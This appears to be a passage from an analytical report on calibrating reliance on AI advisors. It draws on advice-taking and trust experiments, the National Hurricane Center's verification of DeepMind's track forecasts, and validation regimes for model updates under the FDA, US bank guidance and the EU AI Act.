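| Advisor | Weight fitted to all rounds together | Weight of advice, averaged over people |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The first method gives more weight to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. The gap between the columns suggests that people moved a larger fraction of the way toward the advice in those rounds. The gap is also a reason to distrust any single number for "how much people rely on AI". The differences between advisors in the first column are well within the margin of error.

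People may have given too much weight to their own forecasts. In a late round where both AIs gave ordinary advice, participants' final forecasts were off by 30.3 on average, while a simple average of the two AIs' recommendations was off by 25.0. This comparison uses only one round per person.

People don't always collect advice that is available to them. When participants had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see the personal AI's forecast, they obtained it in 51% of rounds. When the code had ten characters and the limit was sometimes only eight seconds, they obtained it in 25%. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it in the ten rounds that required a code. The longer codes came later in the game, so some of the decline may be due to the tasks or to fatigue.

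The study also tested an advisor that offsets its rival's error. If the personal AI's forecast was 40 too high, the enterprise AI's forecast would be 40 too low, so their average was right. Participants' average error was 5.5 lower with this advice, but the 95% range ran from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher, so the difference may have been due to chance. The researchers could construct this advice only because they knew the outcomes. An advisor that did this in practice would have a record exactly as bad as its rival's, even while it was helping people.

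### Trust that follows the last few answers

Trust also changes during use. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people rated their trust in a simulated AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 questions, once they had learned who was right. Graduates answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, with 30 graduates or 20 doctors in each condition. The well-calibrated version of the AI was right 71% of the time, while the doctors were right 74% of the time without it.

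Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Yet the calibrated AI's chance of being right depended only on the confidence it displayed, which ranged from 50% to 95%, so a bad run was due to chance. Once users had learned that they could trust the displayed confidence, the last few results should not have affected what they did next.

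People's reported trust only partly followed the AI's record. Trust had a correlation of 0.35 with the AI's accuracy over the previous five questions, and the best of five methods for predicting trust reached a correlation of 0.51.

The researchers then adapted the help to the user's trust. The AI added an explanation supporting its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. The supporting explanations reduced wrongful rejections at low trust by 13% to 31%, and the counter-arguments reduced wrongful acceptances at high trust by 10% to 23%. Giving supporting explanations all the time worked less well and made the doctors' decisions less accurate. A forced ten-second pause at high trust also helped, but an "AI is thinking" message at low trust did not.

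In a test with a real language model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, adapting the explanations raised accuracy from 58% to 68% at moments of very low or high trust. These comparisons are imperfect because the explanations can change later trust, so the low-trust moments in one group may involve different people and questions from those in the other. In everyday use, an AI would also have to estimate the user's trust, which none of the five methods did well.

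### Professionals at work

Most of these participants were online workers in sessions of less than an hour, with a few dollars at stake. Their advisors were also weak by current standards. Keeping a third of the weight on one's own forecast reduces accuracy only a little when the advisor is mediocre, but the loss grows as advisors improve. However, people may already give today's AI systems more weight than they gave an unknown model in 2019.

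The evidence suggests that professionals rely too little on algorithms' advice. Kovach and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nikhil Agarwal and others in which radiologists reading X-rays gave an AI's assessments too little weight compared with their own. In Logg's experiments, people who made forecasts for a living used an algorithm's advice less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result, although professional knowledge can justify overruling an algorithm in other cases.

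Field studies have followed people who use algorithms at work, such as retail managers setting prices and warehouse workers packing orders. According to Liu and Sinchaisri, these workers often depart from the algorithm's recommendations, depending on their incentives, beliefs and how much discretion they have. In a large field experiment in warehouses, published in 2022, Jiankun Sun and colleagues redesigned a packing algorithm to account for the changes workers tended to make, and the workers then overrode it less often.

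These studies show how often professionals follow an algorithm, but they did not vary its accuracy. They can't show how soon someone who has used an advisor for months would notice that it had got worse. Yin and colleagues raised that question in 2019, and none of the experiments described here ran long enough to answer it.

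## How do institutions decide how far to rely on an AI advisor?

Some institutions have measured the accuracy of their advisors for decades, and the US National Hurricane Center is among the best documented. Its forecasters consult many computer models and issue their own official forecast, and each year they publish a report comparing both with what the storms did. In 2025 they began using AI models, one of which soon predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecast.

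### How the center scores a forecast

Every six hours, the center forecasts a storm's position and maximum wind at eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. After the season, staff compare these forecasts with the "best track", their own reconstruction of what happened. The track error is the distance between the forecast and best-track positions, and the intensity error is the difference in maximum wind.

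*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) measures a forecast's skill as the percentage by which its error is smaller than a baseline's. The baseline for forecasts of a storm's track is CLIPER5, a simple model that uses the storm's current motion and the usual behaviour of past storms but no data on the state of the atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the average error at 48 hours was 190.6 nautical miles for CLIPER5 and 53.4 for the official forecast, a skill of 72%.

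The baseline matters because some seasons are harder than others. The center's average five-day intensity error in the Atlantic rose from 13.6 knots in 2020–24 to 20.4 knots in 2025, but the baseline's error rose more, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, so skill went up from 32% to 46%. A performance target that ignores difficulty can therefore mislead. The center missed its 2025 goal of a 10-knot error at 48 hours by 3.7 knots, although its skill at that range was slightly above the five-year average.

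Correcting for difficulty works less well at long range. Between 1990 and 2009, CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in the official track error at 24 hours, but only 23% at 120 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues also consider CLIPER5 less useful for judging forecasts of a single storm.

To compare models, the center leaves out any that were available less than two thirds of the time and uses only the forecast cycles that all the remaining models covered. It also scores only guidance that forecasters could have used. The main American global model, for example, finishes its noon run about an hour after the official forecast goes out, so the center scores the previous run, adjusted to the storm's latest position.

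### A consensus aid that learns from past errors

The center also scores consensus aids, which combine several models. Some are plain averages, but HCCA, the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program's Corrected Consensus Approach, weights its component models by their past performance and tries to correct their biases.

In the Atlantic in 2025, HCCA, which corrects for past errors, had track errors 11% to 15% smaller than those of TVCA, a plain average, at every forecast range. Over 2023–25, the two did about equally well, with TVCA slightly better at longer ranges. FSSE, which also corrects for past errors, had an average five-day error of 229 nautical miles in 2025, compared with 190 for TVCA. The aids don't all combine the same models, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of weighting, but they fit the forecast combination puzzle: weights estimated from a record help in some years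 and not in others.

A corrected consensus also depends on its models staying the same. Suppose a model's tracks have been running 30 miles too far west, and the consensus moves them 30 miles east to compensate. If the developer then fixes the bias, the old correction puts the tracks 30 miles too far east.

### DeepMind's first season

The National Hurricane Center worked with Google DeepMind to develop an AI hurricane model and used it experimentally in 2025. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, staff and their partners tested the AI tools before using them for operational decisions. As forecasters gained experience during the season, they began using the tools as guidance alongside the older models. The Q&A describes the testing as thorough but gives no minimum score for passing.

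The first prominent test was Hurricane Erin that August. Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reported that DeepMind had the best forecasts of track and intensity for the first 72 hours. Hogsett said the center doesn't like to judge a tool by one success or failure, and a single storm is indeed very little evidence.

The full-season comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific because DeepMind's model was not yet available. The table shows average track errors, in nautical miles, for the forecast cycles that all the models shared.

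| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's errors were 15% to 18% smaller than those of the official forecasts at one to three days ahead, about the same at four days and slightly larger at five. In the eastern Pacific, the errors were about equal for the first day. DeepMind's advantage then grew, reaching 27% at four days, and was 22% at five.

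Cangialosi and colleagues say that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the official forecast in the Atlantic. That fits the skill scores at 72 hours, which were 77% for DeepMind and 72% for the official forecast. Because both forecasts are much better than the baseline, a large difference in miles of error becomes a small difference in skill.

The eastern Pacific results also show why errors should be compared over the same forecast cycles. The official five-day error averaged 100.2 miles over all 67 forecasts that season, but 111.9 miles over the 49 in the comparison. Comparing DeepMind's 87.3 miles with the full-season figure would have cut its lead from 22% to 13%, because the 18 forecasts with no DeepMind counterpart were easier than average.

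DeepMind did less well on intensity. Its errors were smaller than the official forecast's at only three of the eight ranges in the Atlantic (36, 48 and 60 hours) and at none in the eastern Pacific. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* says it beat the official Atlantic intensity forecast at most ranges, but the center's table does not support this.

These samples are also small. The Atlantic comparison has 59 five-day forecasts, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. If each storm contributed ten forecasts whose errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 59 would provide about as much information as 11 independent forecasts. One storm can also change a season's average error. Local 10 reports that Hurricane Melissa alone raised the American global model's Atlantic errors by 20% to 30% at ranges of four to seven days.

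### The center's public claim

In the same Q&A, Hogsett encouraged everyone to focus on the official forecast, calling it "the most skillful and consistent, surpassing any individual model forecast". But the center's own March 2026 report shows that DeepMind's track forecasts in 2025 were better than the official ones at seven of the eight ranges in the Atlantic and six in the eastern Pacific.

The claim is easier to defend over a longer period. In the Atlantic over 2023–25, the European physics-based model was the best single model in the center's comparison, with about 5% less skill than the official forecast at most ranges. That comparison doesn't include DeepMind's model, which had only one season of forecasts. So the claim was probably a fair summary of experience with the older models, but it was out of date for the newest one.

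The official forecast still had advantages in intensity and consistency, but the general claim left out that a model was already giving better track forecasts at most ranges.

### A second season

By 6 September 2026, DeepMind's hurricane track forecasts were as much as 30% better than the official ones at five days. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) cites this figure from an analysis by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, which covered the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific together.

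That is a big increase on 2025, when the five-day lead was only 6% across the shared Atlantic and eastern Pacific forecasts combined. But a strong El Niño had moved much of the activity to the Pacific, where DeepMind's lead was already larger. With the same errors in each basin but nine tenths of the forecasts from the Pacific, the 2025 lead would have been about 18%. The change in the mix of storms could therefore account for half of the apparent improvement.

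HCCA predicted intensity more accurately than DeepMind, which was only about as accurate as the official forecast. The best advisor therefore depended on the question, and anyone who trusted DeepMind's intensity forecasts as much as its track forecasts deserved would have relied on them too much.

The AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts shows a starker version of the same problem. In 2025 it had lower track errors than the official forecast across the Atlantic and Pacific, but no skill on intensity. Local 10 attributes this largely to training on coarse historical data, in which hurricanes look weaker than they were. DeepMind's training data also included the recorded intensities of past hurricanes. (The earlier experiment that removed strong storms from an AI model's training data produced the same kind of error.)

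In August 2026 the European developers added a correction that cut the intensity error to a third in backtests on the 2025 season. If the result holds for new storms, the old intensity record now greatly understates the model's accuracy. But the correction applied only to the model's single forecast, so users still had reason to distrust intensity predictions from the ensemble, the set of varied forecasts that professionals prefer.

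The Atlantic's only hurricane of 2026, Isaias, made landfall near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. Conventional models at first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the Florida Panhandle from the start. *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the National Hurricane Center moved its official track east on 7 October, but kept it west of the tracks from DeepMind's model and the HCCA consensus model. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the center's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's model did.

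*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports, from Franklin's preliminary figures, that in mid-October DeepMind's track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The center published its verification of 2025 at the end of March 2026, so its final figures for 2026 will probably come out in spring 2027. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms in the Atlantic, so those figures will contain little evidence about hurricanes there. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) lists 20 named storms and ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific.

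### Why not simply follow the best model?

Forecasters give DeepMind considerable weight. In one forecast for the Pacific storm Iselle in August 2026, the National Hurricane Center put its track between HCCA and the average of DeepMind's ensemble, and in another it put the track closest to DeepMind's average. But forecasters decide how much weight to give DeepMind storm by storm, and they also care about how much the forecast changes from one update to the next.

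A model can move a storm's predicted landfall back and forth every six or 12 hours. The center prefers to change its forecast gradually, because an evacuation is expensive and hard to reverse. Local 10 says the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to do this.

Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, shows the trade-off between accuracy and consistency. DeepMind's forecasts had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but its early ones jumped around, while the official track moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner and was more consistent about timing.

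A little caution can even improve accuracy. Suppose new guidance moves a track 60 miles east, and such shifts have turned out to be correct 70% of the time and have completely reversed the other 30%. If forecasters move their own track a share *λ* of the way, their expected squared error is

0.7 × (60 − 60*λ*)² + 0.3 × (60*λ*)²,

which is lowest when *λ* is 0.7. The typical error (the square root of this figure) is then 27.5 miles. Moving the whole way gives 33 miles and moving halfway gives 30. So a forecaster who wants extra steadiness and goes only halfway loses just 2.5 miles.

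In the eastern Pacific in 2025, the official forecast's five-day error was about 25 miles larger than DeepMind's. Keeping the forecast steady probably explains only part of the gap. The rest presumably came from giving weight to less accurate models. That was reasonable when DeepMind's model had almost no record, but it becomes harder to justify with each season that DeepMind's model is the most accurate.

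Michael Brennan, the center's director, told Meszaros that the center blends the best models because every storm poses different challenges. Hogsett adds that AI and physics-based models make different kinds of errors. If so, a good blend should beat DeepMind alone. When the official forecast does worse than DeepMind, either the blend's weights are wrong or forecasters are giving up some accuracy for another goal. The center could show which by publishing, next to its official forecast, the blend it would have issued if accuracy were all that mattered.

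Meteorologists also worry that because they can't see why an AI model is right, they can't tell when it is about to be wrong. That is a good reason to watch for unusual storms, but a weaker reason to discount the model in ordinary cases, where two seasons of results show how often it has been right.

### New versions in the middle of the record

The 2025 record covers more than one version of DeepMind's model. Google updated its hurricane tracker that September, and about 70% of the Atlantic season's activity came after 10 September. For 2026 Google raised the maximum number of forecasts in the ensemble from 50 to 1,000, and by September it was also running an experimental successor, WeatherNext 3. Meszaros reports that AI weather models can get updates within months or even weeks, while physics-based ones get them once a year at best.

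So far the record has carried over well. DeepMind's track forecasts were the most accurate in both seasons, and an analysis of Isaias by the company HurriLab found all of DeepMind's current versions in a near tie. Hogsett, who led the center's adoption of AI models before leaving in 2026, founded HurriLab. Running several versions on the same storm is a good way to compare them, but results from one storm don't establish how the versions differ on others.

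A fixed baseline helps weather forecasters deal with changing model versions. The current version of their baseline, CLIPER5, uses data ending in 2004, so the National Hurricane Center can measure each year's models against the same standard. Before each season, the center also reviews which models to include in its consensus aids.

The center's own record has a similar problem. The center sizes the cone on its public maps using its official forecast errors from the previous five years, with circles large enough to contain two thirds of them. For 2026 the five-day circle in the Atlantic had a radius of 200 nautical miles, down from 213. If forecasters improve quickly by following better models, five years of past errors will make the cone too wide. The cone would be too narrow if a new model version turned out worse, which would be more dangerous.

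### Medical devices: approval for changes not yet made

Hurricane forecasters can try a new version beside the old one and decide later how much to use it, but a medical regulator has to decide whether a company may release a new version for use with patients. A company with US clearance for a device normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the device's intended use. A company that retrains an AI tool every few months could therefore be applying for clearance constantly.

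In December 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to approve predetermined change control plans, which describe changes to a device before the company makes them. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the company should describe the changes it intends to make and how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It should also assess the benefits and risks, including those of combining several changes.

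Suppose a tool detects strokes on images from two brands of scanner. Its plan could allow the company to retrain it for a third brand if the new version detects at least 90% of strokes on each brand and raises no more false alarms than before. An update that meets these conditions needs no new application, but one that fails can't be released under the plan. A version meant to find tumours would need a separate application because it has a different purpose.

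The FDA judges the test before anyone knows the result, which makes it harder for a company to choose a favorable test afterwards. But the company usually runs the tests itself, and although the FDA can inspect the records, it doesn't approve each update before release.

A plan must also specify which earlier version the new one has to match. In 2021 Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied what they called bio-creep, in which a series of individually acceptable updates gradually makes a device worse. If each version may be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates can lose ten points. Comparing every version with the original limits the total loss to one point. Similarly, under US law, a company that seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to a rival's must compare it with the version the FDA cleared, not with one later changed under a plan.

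### Banks: independent validation and parallel tests

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, how much a portfolio could lose and which payments look suspicious. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on these models, known to bankers by its Fed number, SR 11-7. They told banks to have each model checked by people who had not built it and did not depend on it, rather than asking supervisors to approve each one.

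That validation meant examining whether the model's design and data made sense, monitoring whether it still worked as intended, and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. Banks were to review each model at least once a year and validate material changes. What counted as material was a matter of judgment, so a small recalibration might need only a light check.

For models that banks adjust often, SR 11-7 recommended running the original and adjusted versions in parallel and comparing both versions' predictions with actual outcomes. If the adjusted version did no better, it said the bank should consider further changes before replacing the original. A customer can make the same kind of comparison before an AI company retires a model by giving the old and new versions the same questions.

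Under the guidance, banks were also to record when people overruled a model and check how those decisions turned out. If overruling the model consistently improved the results, the model probably needed work. The hurricane center's figures allow the opposite check, because they show when forecasters would have done better to leave a model's predicted track unchanged.

Under SR 11-7, a bank that bought a model from a vendor still had to validate it for its own use, even if the vendor kept the code secret. The bank also had to plan for losing access to the model. Such planning is demanding for a bank that uses a commercial language model, because the maker may promise only 60 days' notice before withdrawing it.

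In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the existing guidance on model risk, with SR 26-2. The new guidance gives banks more freedom to match their checks to the risk a model poses, but it excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks still have to manage the risks of a chatbot that advises their staff, but the guidance doesn't specify what evidence a new version of the chatbot needs.

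Regulators have gone further for trading risk by turning a model's record into a number. Under rules that the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed in 1996, a bank uses its model to estimate a daily loss that should be exceeded on only 1% of days. Supervisors then count how many of the last 250 trading days had losses above the estimate. A correct model would average 2.5 such days.

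| Days with larger losses | Multiplier on the model's risk estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3 |
| 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more | 4 |

The bank must hold more capital as the multiplier rises, so a poor record makes relying on the model more expensive. But even over 250 days, the record depends heavily on luck. A correct model has an 11% chance of five or more days when losses exceed its limit, while a model whose losses exceed its limit on 2% of days on average still has a 44% chance of four or fewer.

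### The European Union's test of substantial modification

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a company sells a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. The company needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance, or if it alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

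Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the company set them out in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's plans, but for most high-risk uses listed in the Act, the company assesses itself. Independent certifiers check some biometric systems and many products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside certification. A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the legal duties of its provider.

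Nobody can yet judge how well this works, because EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large training run, including later fine-tuned versions, as the same model. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

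That threshold helps decide who is legally responsible, but it is a poor guide to whether an old track record still applies, because a little extra training or a new system prompt can change many answers.

The table compares the three sets of rules.

| | What counts as a new model | What evidence the company or bank must renew | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change of purpose, outside an approved plan | A new application; under a plan, the tests agreed in advance | The FDA checks applications and plans; the company tests each update |
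| US banks under SR 11-7 | A material change | Validation of the change, including results where available | Independent staff or outside experts; supervisors examine the process |
| EU high-risk systems | An unforeseen change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | The conformity assessment | Usually the company; an independent certifier for some systems |

In all three, someone has to judge which changes matter before outcomes from the new version are available. None requires a compatibility score, so an update could pass on its average performance and still introduce new kinds of error.

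### Why weather is the favourable case

A five-day hurricane forecast can be checked within a week, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a mortgage was a good risk. If the lender replaces its model every year and needs two years to see who defaults, its evidence about defaults will always come from a model it no longer uses. SR 11-7 acknowledged this problem and told banks to supplement long-range tests with checks over shorter periods.

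Unlike a weather forecast, an AI tool's advice can also change the outcome used to judge it. If a doctor treats a patient because the tool warns of sepsis, and the patient stays well, the warning may have been wrong or the treatment may have worked. In lending, a bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. It therefore has no outcomes for people it rejected but a new model would approve, who are among the most important cases for judging that model.

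Outcomes are also easier to agree on in weather. People seldom dispute where a hurricane went, whereas two tests of the Epic sepsis model disagreed partly because they defined sepsis differently. The best track, the official record of a storm's path, involves some judgment because analysts smooth out small wobbles, and the center grades its own forecasts against it. But outsiders can follow storms by satellite and compare the forecasts themselves. Franklin's analyses showed DeepMind ahead of the official forecast months before the center's yearly report could. A hospital can't publish its patients' records in the same way, and a bank has commercial reasons to keep its results private.

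Finally, many models can forecast the same storm at once, at little extra cost and without anyone having to act on the forecasts. A hospital or bank can similarly run a new model beside the old one without acting on the new model's output, but it still has to wait for outcomes and can't see what would have happened under different decisions.

Even with these advantages, the center has little evidence on the cases that matter most. In an Atlantic season with one hurricane, forecasters get a single chance to see how a new model handles a hurricane landfall, and Google may have replaced the model by the next season.
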